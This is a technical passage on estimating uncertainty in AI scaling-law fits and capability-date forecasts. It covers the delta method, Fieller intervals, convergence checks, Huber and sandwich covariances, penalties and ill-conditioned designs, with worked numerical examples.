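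The 95% interval runs from 10^3.95 to 10^7.34 units. This comes from applying the delta method to the logarithm of compute, since applying it to compute itself gives an interval that starts at minus 1.3 million units. Both ends are still wrong. The lower end is too low because it is below 10^4 units, where the laboratory has already trained a model and the fitted loss is five standard errors above the target. The upper end should not be finite, because the 95% interval for E reaches 2.03, so the data are consistent with the loss never reaching 2.02 at any amount of compute. If the error in E is roughly normal, the chance that the floor is above the target is about 9%.

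Testing each amount of compute x separately gives a better interval, which contains every x for which the target lies within 1.96 standard errors of the curve at x. In the example, this interval starts at about 10^4.7 units and has no upper limit. The five runs can therefore support only a lower bound on the compute needed, and it remains possible that the target is never reached.

Some questions about required resources can be answered without knowing the floor. Zhao and Ren point out that halving the loss above the floor multiplies the required resource by 2^(1/α). In the five-run example, this factor is ten, and the 95% interval for α gives a range of about 8 to 12.

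### Dates and Fieller's method

Dates forecast from a trend have the same weakness in a simpler form. If capability grows at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the rate. Suppose time horizons are one hour today and are estimated to double twice a year, with a standard error of 0.4 doublings per year. Reaching 256 hours takes 8 more doublings, so the estimate is 4 years.

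The delta method gives a standard error of 8 × 0.4 / 2² = 0.8 years and a 95% interval of 2.4 to 5.6 years. Alternatively, the forecaster can divide 8 by each end of the 95% interval for the rate, 1.22 to 2.78 doublings a year, which gives 2.9 to 6.6 years. The second interval is lopsided, as it should be, because a rate below the estimate delays the date by more than a rate equally far above it brings the date forward.

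If the true rate is 2, the delta-method interval contains the true date in about 93% of repeated datasets, close to the intended 95%. But almost all of its misses happen when the fit overestimates growth, so the threshold arrives after the interval ends. This may be the less harmful kind of error for someone preparing for a dangerous capability, but not for an investor or a planner who relies on the latest plausible date.

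Dividing by the ends of the rate's interval works only if the distance is known exactly. Fieller's method covers the general case. Let d be the estimated distance, r the estimated rate and t a candidate for the true time. If t is correct, d − t r should be zero apart from estimation error, so the method calculates

(d − t r) / √(Var(d) − 2t Cov(d, r) + t² Var(r))

and keeps every t for which the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Squaring turns the condition into a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the limits.

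In practice the distance is uncertain too, because today's level is estimated from the trend. A fit that overestimates the growth rate also tends to overestimate the current level, and so to underestimate the distance. If the distance has a standard error of 0.5 doublings and a correlation of −0.8 with the rate, the delta method gives an interval of 2.0 to 6.0 years and Fieller's method gives 2.6 to 7.2. The covariance makes the date less certain here, and leaving it out would lower the delta-method standard error from 1.01 years to 0.84.

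Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, gives a geometric picture of the method. The rate is on the horizontal axis, the distance is on the vertical axis, and an ellipse around the estimate shows its uncertainty. The limits for the time are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the rate is zero, the data are consistent with a rate so close to zero that the time has no upper limit.

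The interval is therefore finite only when the rate differs significantly from zero. Suppose the rate were 0.7 doublings a year, still with a standard error of 0.4 and a known distance of 8. Its 95% interval would run from −0.08 to 1.48. Fieller's method would keep all times later than 5.4 years from now. It would also keep times more than 95 years in the past, but these correspond to negative growth and are meaningless, which leaves a lower bound of 5.4 years on the time to the threshold. If the data are consistent with the distance and the rate both being zero, the method keeps every possible time.

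Franz cites a theorem showing that any method that always gives a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated coverage. The theorem applies to the delta method and to the ordinary bootstrap, which takes percentiles of resampled ratios. Publishing Fieller intervals only when they are finite has the same defect. In one dataset that Franz reanalysed, the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's upper limit was 498, while the other methods all put it below 10.

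The delta method is still adequate in many cases. Franz's simulations support using it when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value, as it is for the rate of 2 ± 0.4. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) also found in simulations that the delta method's coverage can fail when the denominator is closer to zero. Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, recommend Fieller intervals for ratios of regression estimates because their coverage is better. Fieller's method only requires solving one quadratic equation, so there is little reason not to use it for dates.

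Small samples make the problem worse. If the rate of 2 ± 0.4 came from a line fitted to only five models, with the noise estimated from the residuals, the multiplier would be 3.18 instead of 1.96, and the interval for the date would run from 2.4 to 11 years.

Forecasters can also read dates from a published band. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting reasoning models on its capabilities index and drew a 90% prediction interval for the next such model. The band combines 500 bootstrap refits with the scatter of models around the line. Its upper edge reaches a threshold of 166.2 on the index in late May 2026, the trend line reaches it in late September, and the lower edge reaches it at the start of January 2027. Like Fieller's method, this approach keeps every date whose interval contains the threshold.

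Epoch's band may be somewhat too narrow at the far end. Its formula adds the scatter around the line at the same size for every date. For a straight line through n points, the delta method multiplies that scatter by

√(1 + 1/n + (T − T̄)² / Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

where T is the forecast date, Tᵢ are the release dates and T̄ is their average. For Epoch's 13 models and a forecast for January 2027, the factor is about 1.26. The bootstrap refits may already account for part of the difference, since they also vary the slope.

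### A ratio that is easy to estimate

The exponent that determines how to divide a compute budget is also a ratio, but its denominator is far from zero relative to its error. If the Chinchilla formula holds, the best network size grows in proportion to C^a, where C is training compute and a = β/(α + β). *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original study and got 0.3478 for α and 0.3658 for β, each with a standard error of about 0.02. These values give a = 0.513.

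The derivatives of a are −β/(α + β)² = −0.718 with respect to α and α/(α + β)² = 0.683 with respect to β. Ignoring the covariance, the standard error is

0.02 × √(0.718² + 0.683²) = 0.020

The bootstrap gave 0.018, close to the linear estimate even though that estimate leaves out the covariance. We can't infer the covariance from the small gap, because the two input errors are rounded to one significant figure. The linear approximation works here because the denominator, 0.714, is about 25 standard errors from zero.

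A small error in an exponent can cause a large error in an extrapolated forecast. A thousandfold increase in compute calls for a network about 35 times as large, and the 95% interval for the exponent a gives a range of 27 to 44. The number of training tokens per weight is even less certain, because any error that makes the network too large also makes the dataset too small. For models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

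## Checking the optimum and the fitting objective

The covariance formula s²(J'J)⁻¹ describes how noise shifts the minimum of a sum of squares. If the optimizer stops short of that minimum, or minimizes some other quantity, the software still prints plausible-looking standard errors. Both problems have affected widely used AI results.

### The Chinchilla interval

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their loss formula to more than 400 training runs and reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, the exponent for the best network size. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 runs, which they reconstructed from the colours and positions of points in a published chart. Their standard error for a was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, about 50 times as wide as the original. By the square-root rule, an interval as narrow as the original would need about 2,500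 times as many runs, or 600,000.

One of the lead researchers on the Chinchilla study later traced the problem to the optimizer. The code averaged the fitting loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it divides every gradient by the number of runs, so an optimizer with a fixed stopping threshold stops farther from it. The original fit stopped early. The bootstrap refits did too, and the interval was narrow because their parameters hardly moved from their starting values.

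The estimates were wrong too. They implied about 70 training tokens per weight at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the study's two other methods and the refit all give about 20, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text introduced a separate error. The change is only a quarter of a standard error, but it raises the data penalty by 13% at 10¹¹ tokens because nobody adjusted B to compensate.

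The refit also contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, found that the reconstruction had misplaced some labels on the chart's size axis, which made the model sizes wrong by about 10%. Correcting them lowered A from 482 to 370 and α from 0.35 to 0.33. The standard errors of both exponents stayed at 0.02, so the objection to the original interval still holds.

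The five-run example shows why the bootstrap did not reveal the problem. Suppose the optimizer starts with E at 1.97, adjusts A and α to fit the noise-free losses, and stops without moving E. It ends with α at about 0.28 instead of 0.301. If the laboratory then simulates fresh noise many times and refits from the same start, the optimizer repeats the same error each time. Because E stays at 1.97, α varies by only about 0.005, and the resulting 95% interval, about 0.27 to 0.29, excludes the true value.

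### Tests for convergence

At that false optimum, the gradient of half the sum of squares is zero for A and α and about 0.011 for E, or 0.002 if the software averages over the five runs. Both values for E look small, but they depend on the units. A better test is to calculate (J'J)⁻¹J'r, the remaining step given by the normal equations. Here it would move E by about 0.03, nearly two of its standard errors. At a true minimum, the step for every parameter should be a negligible fraction of its standard error, say under 1%.

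The fitting loss allows a similar conversion. In a least-squares fit, if the sum of squares exceeds its minimum by ΔS, a parameter can be up to √(ΔS/s²) standard errors from its best-fit value. With 240 runs and five parameters, a 2% excess allows a difference of up to 2.2 standard errors.

Excesses of that size occur in practice. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the usual Chinchilla procedure to four published sets of training runs, using 3,125 starting points for each. The best fit for each set had a loss between 2% and 180% above the minimum. More starts usually helped, but on runs from Meta's Llama 3 study, a grid of 32 starts gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125. The procedure does not minimize the sum of squares, so converting these excesses to standard errors gives only a rough guide.

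To find how low the fitting loss could go, Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrote the formula so that every prediction rises with every parameter. Within any box of parameter values, the lowest and highest predictions then occur at two opposite corners. If a measured loss lies outside that range, every fit in the box must miss it by at least its distance from the range. Adding up these minimum misses gives a lower limit on the fitting loss in the box. The algorithm discards the box if this limit is worse than the best fit so far, and otherwise splits the box and repeats. It stops when the fitting loss of the best fit is provably within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. Other fits that are almost as good may still extrapolate very differently.

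Most researchers rely on less demanding precautions. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, call the fitting of scaling laws "surprisingly fragile". The coefficients A and B are often in the hundreds or thousands while the exponents are below one, and the objective is so flat that optimizers tend to stop early, especially when derivatives are estimated from finite differences. The team fitted A and B on a logarithmic scale, used automatic differentiation and restarted the optimizer 2,000 times. They also tried CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients, and it reached equally good fits. Agreement between two very different optimizers is better evidence that a fit has reached the optimum than many restarts of one optimizer.

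Rescaling matters because some optimizers barely move a badly scaled parameter. Kricheli and colleagues fitted several scaling laws in natural units and let the scale coefficients range over eleven or twelve orders of magnitude. In 183 of 900 fits of one law and 510 of 900 fits of another, the optimizer left both coefficients almost exactly where they started and adjusted only the other parameters. The predictions were often still good, so a plot of the curve would not have revealed the problem.

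Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, compared fitting methods on simulated runs, with 9,216 fits per method. These were the largest errors in the exponent a:

| Fitting method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| All five parameters, one random start | 296% |
| All five parameters, grid of starts, squared errors | 74% |
| All five parameters, grid of starts, logarithms of parameters and losses | 44% |
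| Search over α and β only | 34% |

Noise accounts for some of these errors, since the smallest datasets had only eight runs, but the single random start did far worse under the same conditions. In the last method, ordinary regression gives the best E, A and B exactly for each trial pair of α and β, so the optimizer searches over two parameters instead of five. In one noise-free test, this cut the condition number, the ratio of the objective's steepest curvature to its flattest, from 3.5 × 10¹¹ to about 11. With the larger ratio, an optimizer can meet its stopping rule after improving α and β but before settling A and B. Computing the standard errors still requires all five columns of J with any of these searches, because using only the columns for α and β would treat the other three parameters as known.

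It also helps to record why the optimizer stopped. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) counts a fit as converged only if the optimizer met its gradient and improvement criteria, not if it ran out of iterations. This check catches some failures but would not have caught the Chinchilla one, where the optimizer met a stopping criterion that was too loose.

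The spread between restarts measures optimizer noise, so it is not a standard error. Kricheli and colleagues refitted each dataset with 30 optimizer seeds and correctly describe the resulting intervals this way. If every restart found the minimum, the intervals would have zero width, however noisy the data were.

### The Huber loss

Many scaling-law studies minimize a Huber loss instead of a sum of squares. Let r be the logarithm of the measured loss minus the logarithm of the fitted loss, and choose a threshold c. Each run then contributes

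r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and c(|r| − c/2) if |r| > c

With a Huber loss, a run's influence on the fit grows with its residual up to the threshold and then stays constant, which limits the effect of any one failed run. But *User-Friendly Covariance Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2018) notes that minimizing this loss generally gives a biased estimate of a mean. If training failures mostly push losses up, the fitted curve will lie somewhat below the average loss.

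The cap applies to a run's residual but not to its derivatives, so a run in an unusual position, where the curve is very sensitive to some parameter, can still affect the fit strongly. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had very few tokens for their network size. Including them raised β from 0.366 to 0.452 and its standard error from 0.02 to 0.054, despite the Huber loss.

The threshold c determines how far the fit departs from least squares. Hoffmann and colleagues set c to 0.001. Noise of 0.01 on a loss of 2.5 is 0.004 on the logarithmic scale, so if the noise is normal, only about a fifth of the runs fall within that threshold. The fit is then close to one that minimizes the sum of absolute residuals. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) and Videau and colleagues use 0.05, which at the same noise level would put practically every run in the quadratic range. The fit is then effectively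 least squares on the logarithms, and the ordinary formula works if J contains the derivatives of log L (each derivative of L divided by L).

The fitting objective can change the estimates as well as their uncertainties. On the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, Czech and colleagues got a β of 0.459 from squared errors, 0.443 from squared errors of the logarithms and 0.408 from a Huber loss. The exponent a varied less, from 0.557 to 0.567.

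### The sandwich covariance

A more general formula covers the Huber loss and most other smooth objectives. Let F be the total that the optimizer minimizes and uᵢ the gradient of run i's contribution to it. At the minimum these gradients add up to zero. Expanding that condition around the true parameters gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The covariance matrix is therefore

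Cov(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ G H⁻¹, with G = u₁u₁' + u₂u₂' + … + uₙuₙ'

G estimates how much the gradient of F would vary from one dataset to another. Statisticians call H⁻¹GH⁻¹ the sandwich covariance because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. Summing the products run by run assumes the runs are independent, as *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) points out.

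For half the sum of squares, H is approximately J'J. If the noise has the same variance everywhere, G is approximately σ²J'J, and the sandwich H⁻¹GH⁻¹ reduces to σ²(J'J)⁻¹. Similarly, for likelihoods, the sandwich reduces to the inverse of the Fisher information if the assumed variance is correct (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). If the variances are unequal, G accounts for the differences. In the earlier variant of the five-run example with a noisier largest run, the true standard error of 0.0240 for α comes from the sandwich formula with the known noise levels in G.

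With a Huber loss, only the runs within the threshold contribute to the main part of H, while G uses the capped residuals. *Asymptotic normality of robust M-estimators with convex penalty* (2021) makes the same two changes in its variance formula for linear models. Take a large set of runs with a threshold of 0.001 and normal noise of 0.004 on the logarithmic scale. The shortcuts then compare with the sandwich as follows:

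| Formula | Standard error relative to the correct one |
|---|---|
| s²(J'J)⁻¹ | 0.85 |
| s²H⁻¹ | 1.9 |
| H⁻¹ | about 480 |
| H⁻¹GH⁻¹ | 1 |

If the noise had heavy tails, the first formula could give standard errors that are too large instead. The sandwich also avoids the scaling mistakes that are common with the ordinary formula, because doubling or averaging the objective leaves the result unchanged as long as H and G come from the same version. The sandwich also handles weights. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so the inverse of H alone would not give the covariance of METR's estimates.

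The sandwich's main weakness is that it is unreliable in small samples. The residuals in G are smaller on average than the noise, especially for influential runs. With the five runs and an ordinary least-squares fit, the sandwich standard error of α is typically about 40% too small. Multiplying G by n/(n − p), here 2.5, reduces the shortfall to about 6%, but an estimate from five residuals is still very erratic.

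The intervals also depend on how H is computed. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) minimizes a sum of squares from several random starts, then computes its intervals from a numerical Hessian. This is safer than using the approximate inverse Hessian that BFGS, a common optimizer, builds up during its search. If the search took only a few steps, that matrix may still resemble its arbitrary starting value.

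### Penalties

A penalty is an extra term in the objective that favours certain parameter values, usually small ones. Until 3 March 2026, METR mistakenly included one when fitting its success curves. The code in effect maximized ten times the log-likelihood, minus the square of the slope b, which made every curve too shallow.

The penalty's effect on a time horizon depends on how capable the model is. A strong model passes most tasks, so the data mainly fix the upper part of its curve, and the 50% horizon depends on how quickly the curve falls from there. If a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.9 raises its 50% horizon from 8 hours to 9.3. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon, and it also generally lowered the 80% horizons. METR's code still contains the term, but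 now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of ten, so the penalty has no practical effect.

Penalties also make estimates look more precise, because they add curvature to H. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the data alone would estimate it with a standard error of 0.2, which corresponds to a curvature of 25. A penalty centred on zero with a curvature of 5 lowers the average estimate to 0.83, and the inverse curvature gives a standard error of 1/√30, or 0.18. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true slope in only about 87% of repeated datasets. The sandwich formula doesn't correct the bias, and neither does a bootstrap that keeps the penalty in every refit.

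A deliberate penalty can still improve predictions. When METR penalized slopes for differing from their average instead of from zero, predictions for held-out tasks kept improving as the penalty got stronger. Accidental penalties are a greater danger, and they are easy to introduce because some software applies them by default, including the logistic regression in scikit-learn, a popular Python library.

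### Parameters at bounds

When a fit ends on a bound, the gradient need not be zero. The optimizer L-BFGS-B therefore monitors a projected gradient, setting to zero any component that would push a parameter past its bound. *A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation* (2026) checks this quantity again after the fit. A projected gradient of zero shows that the search has finished, but the data may still not have determined the parameter.

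The ordinary gradient helps explain why a parameter ended on its limit. If it is clearly nonzero, the fit would improve beyond the limit, so the choice of limit determines the estimate. If it is close to zero, the data may contain almost no information about the parameter. Kricheli and colleagues had this problem with a law for repeated data that includes a half-life for the benefit of extra network size. Their experiments repeated data but provided almost no information about that half-life, and its estimate often ended at exactly 0.1, the lower limit.

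In both situations, standard errors that treat the limit as the true value are misleading. It is better to widen the limit and refit, or to hold the parameter at several plausible values and report how the other estimates change. In the five-run example, raising the assumed floor E by 0.01 raises α by about 0.008, more than the standard error of 0.0058 that software reports when E is at a limit.

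Fitting log E instead of E removes the bound at zero. But if the best-fitting floor is zero, log E drifts towards minus infinity, its column in J shrinks towards zero, and J'J becomes nearly singular.

Parameter limits can also distort a bootstrap. Videau and colleagues restrict B in the Chinchilla formula to at most 50,000. With the five unusual runs included, Besiroglu and colleagues found a bootstrap standard error of 61,650 for B. Resampling those data under the same limit would cut off part of the distribution and make B look better determined than it is. A quick way to detect this is to count the refits that end on a limit.

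## Checking whether the data can separate the parameters

An optimizer can reach the true minimum of the fitting objective and still leave some parameters almost undetermined. This happens when two columns of the Jacobian are almost proportional, which makes J'J almost singular, or close to having no inverse. The standard errors of such an ill-conditioned fit can be enormous, and they usually reflect real uncertainty about the individual parameters rather than a software error.

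### Signs of an ill-conditioned fit

Take a curve with two parameters, a and b, and scale the two columns of J so that the squares in each add up to 1. Let c be the sum of the products of their entries, which is 0 for unrelated columns and 1 for identical ones. J'J then has ones on its diagonal and c in the other two places. Inverting it gives

Var(a) = Var(b) = σ² / (1 − c²)

Var(a + b) = 2σ² / (1 + c)

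and a correlation of −c between the two estimates. The eigenvalues of J'J are 1 + c and 1 − c, so its condition number is (1 + c)/(1 − c). With standard errors in multiples of σ, the results are:

| c | Condition number of J'J | Standard error of a or b | Standard error of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2.3 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 7.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 22.4 | 1.00 |

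As c approaches 1, the errors in a and b grow without limit, while the error in a + b approaches σ. Near the data, the fitted curve depends almost entirely on a + b, so predictions there stay precise. A forecast that depends on a and b in a different proportion includes much of the larger error in the individual parameters.

With more parameters, the singular values of J, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of J'J, give the same information. Each corresponds to one combination of parameters and measures how far the fitted values move when the parameters move one unit along that combination. The standard error along that combination is σ divided by the singular value.

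Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, call well-determined parameter combinations stiff and poorly determined ones sloppy. They were responding to a claim that models of biochemical reactions are sloppy by nature, which was based on finding eigenvalues spread over about six orders of magnitude in 16 out of 17 published models. In their simulations, unrelated sensitivities gave a spread of about one order of magnitude, and strongly correlated ones gave more than four. They could also remove the sloppiness from a benchmark model by choosing different measurements, so a sloppy fit may be due more to the experiment than to the formula.

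The five-run example is a mild case. Its singular values are 2.96, 1.05 and 0.42, so the condition number is 7 for J and its square, 50, for J'J. Papers report either number. Moving one standard error along the combination of parameters that the data constrain least raises E by 0.015, lowers A by 0.015 and raises α by 0.011. This changes each fitted loss by at most 0.0073, which is less than the noise in a single run.

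The condition number depends on the units of the parameters. If the laboratory expressed A in thousandths, the condition number of J'J would rise from 50 to about 22 million, although the fit would be no worse. Scaling every column of J to the same length first avoids this and gives a condition number of 46 here. Taking derivatives with respect to the logarithms of the parameters, as Tönsing and colleagues did, also avoids it.

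Correlations between estimates don't depend on units, and a value near 1 or −1 is a clear sign that the data can barely separate the two parameters. But correlations compare parameters two at a time and can miss a trade-off that involves many parameters. A better check for a single parameter is its variance inflation factor, which is its diagonal entry in J'J times its diagonal entry in the inverse of J'J. For E this is 5 × 2.301 = 11.5, so having to estimate A and α as well makes the standard error of E √11.5 ≈ 3.4 times as large.

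Fitting software can report small standard errors for parameters that the data do not determine. When J'J has no inverse, SciPy's curve_fit returns infinite variances with its default method. If the parameters have limits, it uses a pseudo-inverse instead, which treats the undetermined combinations of parameters as if they had no error. For example, if J consists of two identical columns of length 1, each parameter gets a standard error of σ/2, although the data determine neither. The singular values of J are therefore worth checking even when the reported errors are small.

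### Runs at one ratio of tokens to weights

In AI research, the best-studied case is the practice of training every model at the same number of tokens per weight, often about 20. If k is that ratio, then D = kN, and the columns for A and B in the Chinchilla formula are

N^(−α) and D^(−β) = k^(−β) N^(α−β) N^(−α)

The second column equals the first multiplied by a constant and by N^(α−β). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, N^(α−β) changes by only 18% over a 15-fold range of model sizes. If the exponents were equal, it wouldn't change.

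An invented example shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and every model is trained on 20 tokens per weight. Then A = 400 with B = 400 gives the same losses as A = 200 with B = 891 at every model size. But for a model with a billion weights trained on 200 tokens per weight, the predicted loss is 0.96 above the floor with the first pair and 0.76 with the second. The compute-optimal ratio is one token per weight with the first pair and about 146 with the second. Further runs at 20 tokens per weight could not distinguish the two pairs, however many were added.

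Kricheli and colleagues prove that when all runs use the same ratio of tokens to weights, the condition number of the A and B block of J'J grows as 1/(α − β)². With the Chinchilla exponents and 14 model sizes between 5 million and 77 million weights, the condition number is between 1,000 and 10,000. The gap between the exponents is 0.018 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, compared with 0.06 for Chinchilla, which would raise the condition number about elevenfold if nothing else changed. The proof also covers three other scaling laws, one of them only while repeated data are still as useful as new data. Changing the fitting objective doesn't help much, because the same growth occurs with any smooth objective that gives every run a weight within fixed positive limits.

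Fitting the exponents too makes the parameters harder to separate. The column for α is the column for A multiplied by −A log N, and the column for β is related to the column for B in the same way, so these two columns create a second weak combination. In numerical calculations, the condition number of the full matrix J'J grew as the inverse sixth power of the gap. For the Chinchilla exponents it was more than 10¹⁴, even with columns scaled to length 1. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so inverting J'J directly would leave only a couple of correct ones. Computing the covariance from the singular values of J loses about half as many digits.

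The interval for A then becomes too wide to be useful. Direct computation at the Chinchilla exponents shows that it is about 10,000 times as wide as the interval for a single coefficient that combines the two penalties. The theorem guarantees only that this ratio grows at least as fast as the inverse of the gap. At a gap of 0.06, the minimum it guarantees is 0.16, which is too low to be informative.

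The combined coefficient belongs to a reduced formula that Kricheli and colleagues recommend for such data:

L = E + ψ N^(−α), with ψ = A + B k^(−α)

If every run uses the same ratio of data to model size, the loss can be fitted with a constant plus a single power law in model size. This form has three parameters instead of five, and runs at three or more model sizes can determine them all. It is exact if the exponents for model size and data are equal, and a close approximation if they are nearly equal. A laboratory can use it to predict the loss of larger models trained at the same ratio, but not to decide how to divide compute between model size and data, or to tell how much of the loss above the constant is due to each.

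### Experiments with spread-out runs

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small language models on five collections of text and fitted four scaling laws to the results. They compared two designs with similar numbers of runs. The narrow design used 12 ratios from 1 to 5 tokens per weight. The spread-out design combined each of ten model sizes with each of 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio ranged from well below 1 to about 55. They tested the fits from both designs on the same held-out models, which were somewhat larger or trained on somewhat more data.

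The spread-out design predicted the held-out models better in 1,460 of 1,500 comparisons (97.3%). Its typical error was 0.156, against 0.237 for the narrow design. The narrow design fitted its own training data better, explaining 98.5% of the variance against 95.3%, so the problem could not be detected from the training fit.

The win rate exaggerates the amount of evidence, because the 30 comparisons within each of the 50 combinations of text collection, scaling law and number of passes through the data used the same trained models with different optimizer seeds. Still, the spread-out design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. Its advantage was much smaller on held-out models within the narrow design's range of ratios, where it won 72% of the time. In a preliminary experiment with ratios of 10 to 15, it won 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance.

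Ill-conditioning doesn't explain all of the advantage. With the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the narrow design predicted poorly even though the standard errors of its predictions were about as small as with the Chinchilla formula. Kricheli and colleagues attribute those errors to bias. Also, the proof that spread-out runs predict better covers only a single ratio, but the narrow design had 12.

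The results on other people's models were weaker. Ten public releases contain enough runs to draw narrow and spread-out subsets of equal size. At the main setting of the design test, spread-out subsets won 47% of comparisons on the five releases with fully trained models and 50% on all ten. They won 53% to 76% of comparisons where only the spread-out subset passed the test. None of the narrow subsets for models above a billion weights used a single ratio, so the case where the theory predicts the largest difference is untested at that scale. The algebra of a single ratio holds for models of any size, but it is unclear how much a large developer would gain by moving from a moderate spread to a wide one.

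The design can change the conclusion substantially. On Wikipedia text, one fit to a narrow design implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.36, while the matching fit to a spread-out design implied 0.68. The second fit is not reliable either, because its loss floor was stuck at zero.

### Testing a design before training

A laboratory can check for this problem before it trains anything, because the columns for A and B depend only on the planned runs and the exponents. Kricheli and colleagues give a quick test that needs only the ratios and an estimate of β. For each ratio k, calculate x = k^(−β). The condition number for A and B stays below a target κ, approximately, if

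variance of x ≥ (1 + average of x²)² / κ

The target is 100 and β is 0.28. The ratios 20 and 400 give x values of 0.432 and 0.187, with a variance of 0.0151. This is above the threshold of 0.0123, so the design passes. The ratios 20 and 100 give a variance of 0.0061, which is below the threshold of 0.0128, so that design fails. A design with a single ratio always fails because its variance is zero.

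Kricheli and colleagues applied the test to 24 published designs, of which 11 passed and 13 failed. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, had 5.5 times the required variance. A set of models at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per weight had about half the required variance. Most of the failures missed the target condition number by less than a factor of four, which leaves the split between A and B uncertain but doesn't make the fit useless. A design that passes may still not separate all the parameters, because the test ignores the exponents and the floor.

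The test's result also depends on the units. If the laboratory counted data in blocks of 20 tokens, the ratios 20 and 100 would become 1 and 5, and the same runs would pass with 1.13 times the required variance. Scaling the two columns to equal length removes this dependence. In the same approximation, the condition number is then 27 for the ratios 20 and 400 and 83 for 20 and 100. It is safer to use the quick test to choose among designs and then compute the full Jacobian for the chosen one. Kricheli and colleagues recommend a similar final check of the exact condition number, which came to 80 for the design that had failed.

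For a fixed number of runs, they suggest using only two ratios, far apart, with half the runs at each and the model sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Ratios in between usually reduce the variance of x, but they help to test whether the formula has the right shape, so a laboratory that doubts the formula may want a few.

### Sums of several power laws

Some researchers add more power-law terms when a single one doesn't follow the data closely. *Discovering Scaling Exponents with Physics-Informed Müntz-Szász Networks* (2026) proves that two such sums with different exponents can't be the same function, so exact knowledge of the function would determine the exponents. But a handful of noisy runs over a limited range gives only a rough estimate of the function.

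*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) examines a seven-parameter formula made up of a floor plus three power-law terms in model size. If the three exponents are equal, only three of the seven columns of J are independent. The coefficients' columns are identical, the exponents' columns are multiples of one another, and the floor's column is the third. If two of the terms have coefficients of zero, at most five columns are independent, because changing those terms' exponents has no effect. Adding unnecessary terms therefore makes the matrix singular, or nearly singular if the data are noisy.

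Fixing the gaps between the exponents leaves five parameters, but the fit is still fragile. When the range of model sizes is narrow, the condition number of J grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the range's logarithmic width. Covering a tenfold range instead of a hundredfold one halves that width, so the lower bound on the condition number is four times as high for J and 16 times as high for J'J. Zhao and Ren suggest either widening the range or going back to one power law and a floor.

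Even that simpler formula has a weak combination, the trade-off between floor and exponent seen in the five-run example. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the formula to training runs that span about four orders of magnitude of compute and gets different exponents for different assumed limits on the floor. To address this, the paper uses a curve with two regimes, which puts the floor at about 0.106. In the second regime the exponent is about 0.03, so a tenfold increase in compute reduces that term by only 7%, which makes the term hard to tell apart from a floor.

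Zhao and Ren also remove the floor by subtracting each loss from the next. If the runs are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of successive differences gives the exponent. In the five-run example, the first two differences are −0.5 and −0.25, and their ratio of one half gives α = 0.301. This is a good starting value for the optimizer but a poor final estimate, because with noise of 0.01 its standard error would be 0.032, compared with 0.013 for the full fit. The estimate loses information about the exponent by using only three of the five runs, and subtracting the losses does not add any.

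### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some parameters can't be separated even with unlimited, noise-free data. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an example. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe its original method, which predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = α_b (C_m − D_b)

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks had scores for only some of the models.

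The predicted scores don't change if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if all the slopes double and all the capabilities and difficulties halve. As a result, the capability and difficulty columns of the Jacobian J add up to exactly zero, and so does a weighted sum of the capability, difficulty and slope columns. J therefore has two singular values of zero, and J'J has no inverse. Each trade-off involves hundreds of parameters, so correlations between pairs may not reveal it.

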